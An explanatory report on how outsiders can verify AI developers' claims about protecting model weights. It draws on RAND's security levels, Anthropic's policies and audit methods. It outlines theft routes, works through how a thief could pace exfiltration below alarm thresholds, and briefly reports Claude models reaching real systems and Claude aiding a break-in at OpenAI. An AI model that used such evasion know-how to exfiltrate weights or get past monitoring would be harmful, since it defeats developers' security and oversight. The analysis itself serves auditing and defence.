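# Verifying frontier AI developers' claims about the security of their model weights

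## What would count as proof that model weights are secure?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, converts text into numbers, combines these with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and converts the result back into text. Nearly everything the model can do depends on the values of its weights. Training is expensive. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are stored in files, which total several terabytes for the largest models, and anyone who copies the files has the trained weights without paying for the training.

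Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, publish safety frameworks that commit them to protecting the weights of their more dangerous models against named kinds of attacker. Governments, customers and the public cannot see the servers, so they have to decide what evidence would justify believing a developer. That depends on what a thief would gain, where the copies are, and exactly what the developer claims.

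### Why a stolen copy works without the safeguards

According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of how its layers fit together) to use it without restriction or monitoring. In 2024, RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is simple enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

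Many of the safeguards that ordinary users encounter are programs and procedures separate from the model. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes classifiers that check conversations as they happen, monitoring after the fact, and the vetting of users who want exemptions. Someone who stole the weights would get none of these safeguards. Anthropic has itself released the same weights with different restrictions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is, but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers, while Mythos 5 was open only to invited users.

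Training gives the weights some built-in protection by teaching the model to refuse certain requests, but further training can weaken those refusals. Anthropic makes a version of Claude for national security users that refuses less often, and a thief with the weights and some skill could try to do the same.

Using a model without permission is a smaller loss than stealing its weights. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling firms got hold of a key in April 2026 that let them query Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. The models stayed with Anthropic, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. A developer can't cut off a stolen copy that runs on someone else's machines. Distillation also leaves the original weights in place. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026)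 explains that the attacker captures a model's outputs and trains another model on them.

### Where the copies sit and how a thief could reach them

A developer cannot keep its weights in one secure place, because they must be on the machines that train and run the model. During training, they sit on a cluster of thousands of chips, which saves intermediate versions. Once the model is on sale, every group of servers that answers customers needs a copy in working memory. Researchers load copies to adjust or study the model, staff run it for their own coding, and backups add more copies.

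Other companies' data centers also hold copies of the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic offered its leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, through its own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The national security version ran in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* concludes that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies hosting copies of them. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but they ordinarily have to be decrypted while the chips run the model.

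RAND counted 38 ways to get at weights, and Anthropic sorts the routes it defends against into six categories. In general terms, a thief could go through:

- staff devices, by way of a malicious attachment, a fake login page or a tampered accessory (RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a machine);
- the supply chain, meaning the outside software, equipment and vendors that a developer relies on;
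- physical access to a data centre, an office or a discarded disk;
- cloud infrastructure, where a wrongly configured storage area or a flaw at the provider can expose a copy;
- excess privileges, when an account can reach more than its owner's job requires and a stolen password therefore opens more doors;
- insiders, people with legitimate access whom an attacker has bribed, blackmailed or placed in the job.

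Real operations combine several of these methods. A thief might enter through a contractor's laptop, use a zero-day (a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about or has not fixed) to gain more access, and then look for the least guarded copy. The last step is usually to transfer a very large file out, and its size helps the defender. Transferring two terabytes takes about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but more than two days at ten megabytes per second. Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth for this reason, though the limit does not stop someone from carrying out a disk.

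### Three claims that need different evidence

"Our weights are secure" can mean that a particular control exists, that it works throughout a period, or that the whole defence stops a given attacker. People often confuse these three claims.

Two-person approval, for example, is one of ten controls that Anthropic names. It requires a second employee to approve a request for access to the weights. In an afternoon, an outsider can confirm that the control exists by reading the configuration, asking an employee to request access alone, and watching the system deny the request, but this shows only how one system behaved on that day.

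Evidence that a control such as two-person approval worked all year has to come from across the whole period, preferably from a record that survives when the control fails. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests were off for all traffic from its human-feedback vendors, some 50,000 people. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also reported the lapse. Anyone checking that the filters existed would have found them, because Anthropic was using them elsewhere. The setting that disabled them also disabled the log of what they would have caught, so an auditor reading that log would have seen no alarms. Anthropic could look back only because it had kept transcripts separately; it ran a new classifier over them and found no evidence of concerning misuse. These filters do not guard weights, but two-person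 approval could lapse the same way if someone left an emergency override on or never enrolled a new cluster.

The fault may also lie with another company. Claude models got into real computer systems in three incidents, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment.

The claim that the defence stops a given attacker covers every route to every copy of the weights. One successful theft refutes it, but one failed attempt shows only that a particular team, in the time it had, did not get in by the routes it tried. The defence may also face repeated attempts. RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation succeeds at a given step, and RAND warns that the combined chance is higher when many operations are likely. If each full attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance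 that at least one of 50 succeeded would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

This claim also includes a negative one, that nobody else has a copy of the weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer would not find anything missing. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

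How much comfort to take from "we have seen no theft" depends on how likely the developer was to notice one. Suppose an outsider starts by giving theft a probability *p*, and the developer would detect a theft with probability *d*. If the developer has detected nothing, and raises no false alarms, the probability of an undetected theft is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

An outsider might initially put the chance that a developer's model weights have been stolen at 10 per cent. If the developer reports no theft, that estimate should fall to about 1 per cent for a developer that would catch nine thefts in ten, but only to just over 8 per cent for one that would catch two in ten. These numbers are invented, but they show why an outsider has to examine a developer's ability to detect theft before treating the lack of a report as evidence that the weights are secure.

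No single test can show that model weights have not been stolen and could not be. If testers try to steal the weights today and fail, someone may still have copied them last year, and fixing the vulnerability afterwards would not recover that copy. A serious case would need a full inventory of copies, access records going back to when the weights were created, tests of the main routes for theft, and some measure of how well monitoring detects a theft in progress. Even this evidence would show only that theft is unlikely, so "proof" in this field can rarely mean more than strong assurance. Security specialists use "assurance" to mean evidence from a qualified and independent party that gives others reason to believe a claim.

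### Five questions to ask of any evidence

Whatever form the evidence takes, the same five questions help to establish how far it reaches.

1. Who examined? The examiner needs the skill to find problems and the freedom to report them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) revealed that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

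2. With what access? An examiner may have read public documents, interviewed staff or worked inside the systems. The evaluator METR sets a good example in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a different part of Anthropic's February report. METR lists what it saw, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

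3. Over which systems? Auditors call the set of systems they agree to examine the assessment boundary. A finding about a developer's own offices does not extend to the copies at its cloud partners.

4. Against which attacker? A defence that stops criminals may fail against an intelligence service. Anthropic, for one, designs its current protections against most non-state attackers and leaves state attackers with new zero-days out of scope.

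5. How long ago? Evidence ages in both directions. A METR researcher spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. Meanwhile new data centres come into use, at providers whose security varies, and an old clean result does not cover them.

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, too low to stop capable state hackers, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That doesn't show the rating was wrong, and Anthropic's own account matches the rating on state attackers. But a reviewer without inside access has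 little means of checking whether a control worked all year, and a favourable rating made from outside would have had the same weakness.

### The ladder of evidence

The available evidence can be roughly ranked by how much of it someone other than the developer has checked. At the lowest level, outsiders rely on the developer's word.

The lowest rung is the developer's own description: a safety framework, a risk report, a list of controls.

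The next kind of evidence is a certificate from an outside auditor, who compares the company's controls with a published security standard, such as ISO 27001, and states whether they conform.

An attack test is an attempt to break in rather than a comparison. It is usually a penetration test, an authorised attack on defined systems within a limited time. In a red-team exercise, the attackers pursue a goal, such as copying the weights, by any agreed route. Some companies also invite outsiders to look for flaws. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, September 2026) described how researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI with Claude's help. The work was part of a bug-hunting programme, as *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) noted.

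In an inspection, outsiders with a right of entry examine the premises, read internal records and question staff. The inspectors may work for a government or a private auditor, and may keep their findings confidential and publish only a letter with the conclusion.

The strongest evidence is cryptographic proof. A chip signs a statement of which hardware and software a machine is running, and anyone with the right public key can check that the signature is genuine. An outsider who checks it relies more on the chip's design and maker than on the developer.

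Access records and incident reports can support several levels of proof, rather than forming a level of their own. A developer can summarise them, an auditor can sample them, and an inspector can read them in full.

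## What have developers promised, and can the promises be checked?

A developer's own account of its security is weak evidence, but stronger evidence from audits and red teams depends on it, because testers need a stated claim to test. A testable promise about model weights has to name the attackers it covers, the controls meant to stop them, and the point at which the developer must have those controls in place. It also needs someone other than the developer to confirm that they are in place.

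METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Eleven of the frameworks include measures to protect model weights, and the exception is that of Naver, a South Korean internet company.

### What triggers stronger protection

Safety frameworks consist largely of developers' promises to protect a model better if it turns out to have some dangerous capability. The table gives the condition and the promise for seven developers. Anthropic's row follows version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, and the other rows follow the versions that METR compared.

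| Developer | Condition | What the developer then undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections |
| OpenAI | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | At High, apply "appropriate security controls" during development; at Critical, apply safeguards during development whatever the release plans |
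| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" for misuse, machine-learning research or misalignment | Take measures to reduce the risk of severe harm |
| Meta | A model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified | Stop development if Meta cannot reduce the risk, and apply a set of listed measures |
| Microsoft | A model gets a low, medium, high or critical rating on a tracked capability | Use the rating to decide on "appropriate mitigations" and on release |
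| Amazon | A model crosses a "Critical Capability Threshold" for weapons, offensive cyber operations or automated AI research | Apply "appropriate safeguards" |
| xAI | A model crosses numerical thresholds for malicious use or loss of control | Follow procedures that xAI "may utilize" to manage the risk |

All seven frameworks also have measures specific to weights, but the wording of the condition for applying them limits what an outsider can check. The developer usually judges for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold, and this can be hard to determine. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

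The word "appropriate" makes OpenAI's and Amazon's promises hard to check for a different reason. An outsider could show that either company had broken its promise if it had no controls at all. But to show that existing controls were not appropriate, the outsider would first have to establish what the word means.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) left a further gap in the company's promises. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. This began to matter in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Within two weeks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’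 Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had conceded that the framework was out of date and was preparing a new version.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asks OpenAI for transparent outside audits or, failing that, penetration test results, or even a plain statement that competent attackers tried a particular method and failed. It also asks OpenAI to name the attackers it plans to withstand and those it does not, and cites Anthropic's policy as the example to follow.

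### Anthropic's standard of 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. Its ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

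Anthropic defined "most attackers" to include criminal groups, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. The definition excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and employees who can get into the systems that process weights. Anthropic had previously excluded only the most sophisticated state-controlled insiders. It widened the exclusion in version 2.2, arguing that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly changed the risk. This made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first put ASL-3 protections into effect.

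To satisfy the standard, Anthropic had to map the likely attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, and align its defences with established security standards. It had to control access, vet the software and hardware it relied on, monitor its systems and set traps for intruders. It also had to document how copies of a model on other companies' machines would meet the same criteria.

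Few of these promises included a number, but Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees in security or "security-adjacent" work. When it announced that it had implemented the standard, it put the share at 5.2 per cent. An auditor with a staff list could check that figure quickly, though the term "security-adjacent" allows a generous count. In a company of 1,000 people, reclassifying three of the 52 people counted would have brought the share below 5 per cent.

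The standard also called for plans for outside checks. Anthropic expected independent experts to validate its threat model, auditors to sample whether the controls worked, and well-regarded red-teamers to attack its systems periodically. But the findings were to go to Anthropic's management. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard.

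Under the promise, if Anthropic fell short and could not find an interim measure that gave the same level of assurance, it had to delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

### The rewrite of 2026

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic stopped listing required controls for future models because it had found such lists "overly rigid". It now prefers to say what kind of argument a developer should make about the risk and which attackers the argument should cover. Version 2.0, in October 2024, had already replaced some prescribed safeguards with desired outcomes. The details went into a plan that Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its website and describes as non-binding. The plan includes decoy model weights to expose intruders and regular sweeps of offices for listening devices.

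Anthropic also divided the policy into measures it will take regardless of what its competitors do and measures it thinks the whole industry should take. The next table compares both sets with the 2025 standard.

| | ASL-3 Security Standard, May 2025 | Anthropic's own plan, July 2026 | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Most non-state attackers and untargeted state campaigns | The same attackers, through its ASL-3 protections | Opportunistic thieves at first; for the most capable models, teams backed by leading states |
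| Controls | Named categories and a staffing range | "Noteworthy security controls", which Anthropic describes in its Risk Reports | For more dangerous capabilities, roughly RAND's fourth security level (SL4) |
| If Anthropic falls short | Restrict deployment and training; as a last resort, delete the weights | Report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next Risk Report | Delay development, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals all have strong protections |
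| Outside check | Plans for audits and attack tests, with findings for management | A roughly yearly review of procedure, and outside review of certain Risk Reports | Ideally, third parties that decide whether each developer's argument is good enough |

The largest change concerns state attackers. In 2025 Anthropic promised to protect any model that could dramatically speed up AI development with at least an "ASL-4" standard, which would be capable of stopping state-level theft but which it had not yet defined. The aim is now defined more clearly, as RAND's SL4, but Anthropic presents it as advice to the industry. The level of security it recommends depends on which powerful attackers remain outside a credible system of AI governance, so an international agreement could lower that level without any developer improving its defences.

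Anthropic's plan for models that automate AI research includes "moonshot" security research projects. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched them and set more detailed goals for them. An outsider could confirm a launch fairly easily, but would learn little from it about whether anyone can steal the weights.

Anthropic has argued that it cannot reach the higher levels alone. It cites RAND's judgement that SL5, the level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer stopped work until it had such defences, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The company also says it could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but this would have undermined their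 purpose.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, largely accept this reasoning. They add that the old policy was less binding than many readers believed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones. They observe that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that it could lower, and now starts from a lower level that it may raise. They also stress that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite, but came to think that admitting limits was better than retaining promises the company would not honour.

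However, RAND's remark about impossibility concerns SL5, while Anthropic moved SL4 into its recommendations. This weakens the argument, because SL4 may be achievable even if SL5 is not.

The main objection is that outsiders now have less to check. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic promises a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had published a Risk Report on time without examining any servers. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, which would restore something like the 5 to 10 per cent range of 2025.

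Anthropic is right that a company can meet every item on a security checklist and still have insecure weights, and that checklists go out of date. But outsiders can check an argument that weights are secure only if it rests on stated facts. Anthropic now puts those facts in Risk Reports, which it promises to issue every three to six months. It also promises either to keep its practices in line with what a report describes or to report noteworthy changes. If it dropped a control described in a report without saying so, someone could establish that it had broken this promise.

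Anyone checking whether a developer kept a promise would need to know which version was in force. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, though it keeps the old texts and a log of changes online. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic applied version 3 to every model it covered, including those released under earlier versions. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to revise a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He writes that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally.

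### Ten controls and their hidden caveats

Anthropic's two Risk Reports of 2026 each have an appendix on weight security. In February, Anthropic listed ten notable controls:

1. limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments (egress limits);
2. approval by a second employee for access to weights;
3. a block on any software that Anthropic has not approved for employees' devices;
4. physical security keys for logging in, which work only on the genuine site;
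5. a rule that only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems containing weights;
6. technical restrictions that stop anyone writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's perimeter;
7. hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts;
8. separation between parts of the network, so that an intruder in one cannot easily move to another;
9. central monitoring that looks automatically for unusual activity;
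10. rejection of sensitive operations that come from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials.

Some of these controls can be tested as written. A tester could try to run an unapproved program on a staff laptop, or log in from a hotel network with genuine credentials. To check hourly re-authentication, the tester could log in, wait 61 minutes and try to continue without logging in again. But egress limits, network separation and anomaly detection are matters of degree, and Anthropic gave no figures for them. The ten controls are also only a selection. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 of more than 100 new controls, so a company could pass all ten tests and still fail on something it had not listed.

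Redactions make the list harder to interpret. In February, Anthropic marked one of the ten entries, two-person approval, as having text withheld for public safety. By August the list was the same, but the caveats on six of the ten controls were missing, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic did not identify the six, so readers cannot tell which controls have hidden caveats.

There is a good reason to withhold caveats, since the details could help a thief. A caveat about two-person approval, for example, might name the systems that lack it. But without the caveats, readers cannot tell whether a control covers every copy of the weights. Since July, Anthropic's policy has required the company to disclose when it has redacted something, and the company aims to briefly explain why. Saying that six caveats are missing discloses the redactions, but an outsider still cannot rely fully on any of the ten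 controls.

Anthropic shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. It also gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check the August draft for omissions and excessive redaction. The Next Web reported that the check took 24 minutes and that the model's review opened by acknowledging a conflict of interest. Because the model is Anthropic's own, this was not an outside check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so, according to thezvi.

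Anthropic leaves sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-days out of scope, and said in February that stopping them would take more than it had "currently achieved". In August, according to ai.rud.is, it said that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. Its statement about itself is fairly credible, since companies rarely gain by admitting a weakness, but its claim about competitors needs other evidence because Anthropic has no obvious way of inspecting their defences.

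Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse. As developers verify customers more strictly and make it harder to train a rival model on their models' outputs, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

### Turning "egress limits" into a testable claim

When it introduced egress limits in 2025, Anthropic called them preliminary. It hoped in time to make the permitted rate so low that a thief could hardly copy a model before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of the company. It did not publish the rate, and the protection depends on it. For a file of *S* bytes and a connection of *r* bits per second, the transfer time in seconds is

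*t* = 8*S* / *r*,

because a byte has eight bits. A 2-terabyte copy takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. "We limit egress" is true in both cases. In the first, a thief could finish overnight.

The limit must also apply to the combined traffic on all routes. If it allowed each machine 10 megabits per second, a thief who controlled 20 machines could send a different piece of the file from each and finish in about 22 hours. Storing the weights at half the numerical precision would halve that time, though the model would perform somewhat worse. A developer also has to send full copies to its cloud partners, so there are probably faster links that the limit does not cover. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

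Without an alarm, a low limit on the transfer rate only delays theft. At 10 megabits per second, 108 gigabytes can leave in a day. Suppose an alarm goes off when 50 gigabytes have left within 24 hours. A thief using the full rate would set it off after about 11 hours, with 2.5 per cent of the 2-terabyte file. A thief sending 49 gigabytes a day would never set it off and would have the whole file in 41 days. Adding a second alarm at 200 gigabytes a month would mean that a thief avoiding both alarms needed about 300 days.

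With invented numbers, a testable version of the control might read as follows:

> The systems that hold model weights can send out no more than 10 megabits per second in total across all routes except two named links to cloud partners. If 50 gigabytes leave in a day, or 200 in a month, an alarm alerts the staff on duty, who cut the connection within an hour.

A tester could put 2 terabytes of random data where the weights normally sit and try to get it out by every route the developer has listed and any others the tester can find. Random data is worthless to a thief and cannot be compressed, so the test is safe and the timing is reliable. If everything works, the connection shuts off after about 12 hours, with less than 3 per cent of the file outside. The tester might instead find that a backup link runs at four times the stated rate, or that nobody responds to a Saturday alarm until Monday.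 The tester would have to examine the two exempt links separately, since a thief who reached them could ignore the limit.

Publishing the alarm settings would help a thief take the weights slowly enough to avoid setting off the alarm. The developer could instead share the settings with the tester in confidence and publish only the test's date, the size of the dummy file, a general description of the routes tried, and how much of the file got out.

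### What California and the EU require in writing

California and the European Union now require developers to describe their security. California's SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets its capability thresholds and what cybersecurity practices it uses to protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

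The duty to comply gives a published promise legal weight that a voluntary policy lacks. But the law does not set a level of security, which gives developers a reason to be vague. A company that wrote a limit of "10 megabits per second" into its framework would break the law if a misconfigured link ran faster, while one that wrote "appropriate network controls" would be much harder to fault.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to METR, signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also set a "security goal" that names the attackers their defences should stop, including non-state outsiders and insiders. The Code describes these attackers in its own words and does not prescribe one of RAND's levels, so two signatories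 can comply while preparing for quite different attackers. Its security assurance measures check whether the defences meet the goal, through methods such as red-teaming and outside security reviews, and an examiner who sees the goal at least knows which attackers to imitate.

Developers have begun to keep their legal commitments in separate documents from their voluntary ones. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company describes as focused on specific regulatory obligations, includes a section on security risk management. An outsider who wants to hold a company to its promises about weight security therefore has to read both kinds of document, because a promise that appears only in the voluntary one may have no legal force.

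## Can RAND's five security levels serve as an audit standard?

Anthropic advises roughly SL4 protection for the most capable models, but compliance with that advice is only as checkable as SL4 itself. The term comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which was meant to give companies and policymakers a shared understanding of how security measures translate into actual security. People now also use the report's levels as grades, describing a developer as "at SL3". RAND did not design them for that, and calls its lists of measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

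### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in national security. With their help, it sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind an operation. Attackers in each category have all the abilities of those in the categories below.

RAND then compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at weights, including armed break-ins and military takeover. A vector qualified if RAND found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, and RAND describes them as a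 rough average of opinion.

These scores guided RAND's choice of defences. RAND generally put a defence against an attack vector in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weakest attacker categories but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals can ignore those eight. RAND revised the resulting lists of defences over several rounds with the experts, and calls each list a benchmark.

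| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random (OC1) | A log of who accessed the weights; a second login factor |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; a penetration test by an accredited outside firm |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | No more than 20 people able to copy the weights; regular sweeps for unauthorised devices |
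| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies (OC4) | Hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave; a 24-hour wait before code changes take effect |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

The definition of the highest level, SL5, is worded more weakly than the other four. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

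Each level's benchmark includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of good general practice. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

SL3 adds about 40 measures, many of which reduce the number of people and programs that can touch the weights. Authorised users must access the weights through software that makes copying difficult. Up to 100 people may run any code they choose on the weights if its output is limited, and up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network. Employees with access are screened extensively every six months. An elite outside team attacks the system with full knowledge of its design and with employee credentials. The security team must have at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger. RAND also wants two independent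 layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.

At SL4, the weights sit in physically separate setups. RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves a setup in a year to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. A 24-hour wait on changes gives colleagues time to notice if an intruder has used several employees' hacked devices to propose and approve a malicious change overnight. SL4 also includes confidential computing, which processes data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have practical experience of advanced state hackers.

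Under SL5, a developer can store weights either on a network with no outside connection, from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month, or inside tamper-proof devices that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights. RAND says such devices still need to be developed. Everyone who enters the storage area is supervised.

### Taking one measure through an audit

An auditor would still have to decide a lot when checking the limit of 20 people who can copy the weights, even though a numerical limit looks easy to audit. An audit of an imaginary company illustrates this.

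The auditor needs a criterion that another auditor would apply in the same way, and must first decide whom to count as having access to the weights. An engineer with permission to copy them clearly counts. RAND does not say whether to include an administrator who lacks that permission but could grant it to herself, or a technician at a cloud provider. The auditor could count everyone who has the permission and everyone who could obtain it without a colleague's agreement.

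The company supplies a list of 17 engineers as evidence. A list only shows what the company believes, so the auditor also exports the storage system's permission settings and a year of changes to them. The export confirms the 17 names but also shows six administrators who can edit the settings. If all six count, the total is 23 and the company has exceeded the limit.

The auditor then watches one of the six administrators try to add herself to the group that can copy weights. The system holds the change until a second administrator approves it. But another administrator manages an emergency account that skips this approval, so the auditor counts him among the people who can copy the weights, which brings the total to 18. The auditor also asks an employee outside the group to copy a dummy file stored beside the weights, and the system blocks the attempt.

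The year's changes include an exception. For nine days in March, while the company was moving to a new data centre, 26 people had the permission. The company then withdrew it from the extra people, and its logs show that none of them made a copy.

RAND did not specify whether the limit applies every day, in which case the company failed, or to the company's normal arrangements, in which case it passed with an exception. The most useful verdict would be that the company stayed within the limit on 356 of 365 days and that its logs contain no record of copying by the extra people on the other nine. Readers still would not know whether a crime syndicate could steal the weights.

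Other measures need even more interpretation. For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests limiting total output per year to less than 1 per cent of the weights, or 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. But it also suggests a possible quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together those accounts could extract 600 gigabytes a year, 60 times the limit. RAND also warns that a thief might need only a tenth of the data or less, since a compressed or partial copy could still be useful. On that assumption, an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take a useful copy in two months. RAND offers these figures as examples, and an auditor would have to choose between them before testing.

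Auditors cannot check one SL5 measure as written because it calls for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3. That US standard for cryptographic equipment has only four levels.

### Why a full set of measures may not stop the attacker

An auditor could check every measure in the SL3 benchmark and report how many the company had in place. To conclude that the company was at SL3, the auditor would also need to know that the measures together are likely to defeat the attackers in the SL3 definition. That judgement comes from RAND's experts, who disagreed more about the higher levels. For SL4 and SL5, their opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

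If companies that met the SL3 benchmark rarely lost data to criminals, that would be evidence that meeting it protects against them. But few companies hold anything comparable to frontier model weights, and undiscovered thefts would make the benchmark look more effective than it was.

A company could meet the whole SL3 benchmark and still lose its weights to a criminal group. If the group had one zero-day in the software researchers use to access the model and another in the system that limits outgoing data, it could defeat both layers of security even if the company had implemented every measure. RAND advises defenders at SL3 to assume that some attackers have zero-days.

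The definitions also allow some attacks to succeed. SL4 concerns institutions that can each carry out more than 100 operations a year. If a developer stopped 90 of 100 such operations against it, it would have thwarted "most" of them, but ten would have succeeded.

A system's security level can also change while the company's defences stay the same. RAND's feasibility scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND expected some scores to change substantially. If criminals acquire a technique that only intelligence agencies had before, a system may no longer stop them, even though it still meets every item on the 2024 list. An SL3 certificate would therefore need to include both the benchmark version and the date of the assumptions about attackers.

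Conversely, one missing measure doesn't prove that a company is below the level. SL3 includes honeypots, which are traps such as the decoy weights in Anthropic's plan. RAND notes that many experts believe honeypots don't work. If they are right, a company without any is no easier to steal from than one with several. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable.

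SL3 also combines defences against different kinds of attacker. RAND grouped insiders with outside criminal groups because defending against each takes similar investment, though the necessary measures only partly overlap. A company that skipped staff screening might be weak against a disgruntled engineer but strong against a ransomware gang. Rating it "below SL3" would be correct, since the definition covers both, but would not show which attacker could get in.

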